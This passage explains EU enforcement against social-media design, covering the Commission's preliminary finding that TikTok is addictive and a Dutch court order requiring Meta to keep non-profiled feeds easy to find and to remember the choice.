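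The Commission came closer in February 2026, when it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive. It cited endless scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalized recommendation system, and thought TikTok had not properly assessed how these features affected users' wellbeing, especially that of minors. It suggested that TikTok might have to introduce real breaks and change how it recommends videos. TikTok rejected the finding. The finding came two and a half years after the duties began and did not establish a breach, because a company can respond to a preliminary finding before the Commission decides.

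A private lawsuit resolved a simpler question more quickly. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, complained that Facebook and Instagram hid the feeds that don't use profiling and kept returning users to the default. On October 2, 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the choice easy to find and to remember it, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The order covered only users in the Netherlands. The judge didn't need evidence that a feed had harmed anyone, because opening the app was enough to check whether the setting lasted.

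These cases suggest that regulators and courts can enforce a rule requiring a document or an off switch for personalization much faster than a rule about harm. Turning personalization off may also protect people less than they expect. When an EU user does so, TikTok fills the For You page with videos that are popular locally and worldwide, which can include dangerous stunts.
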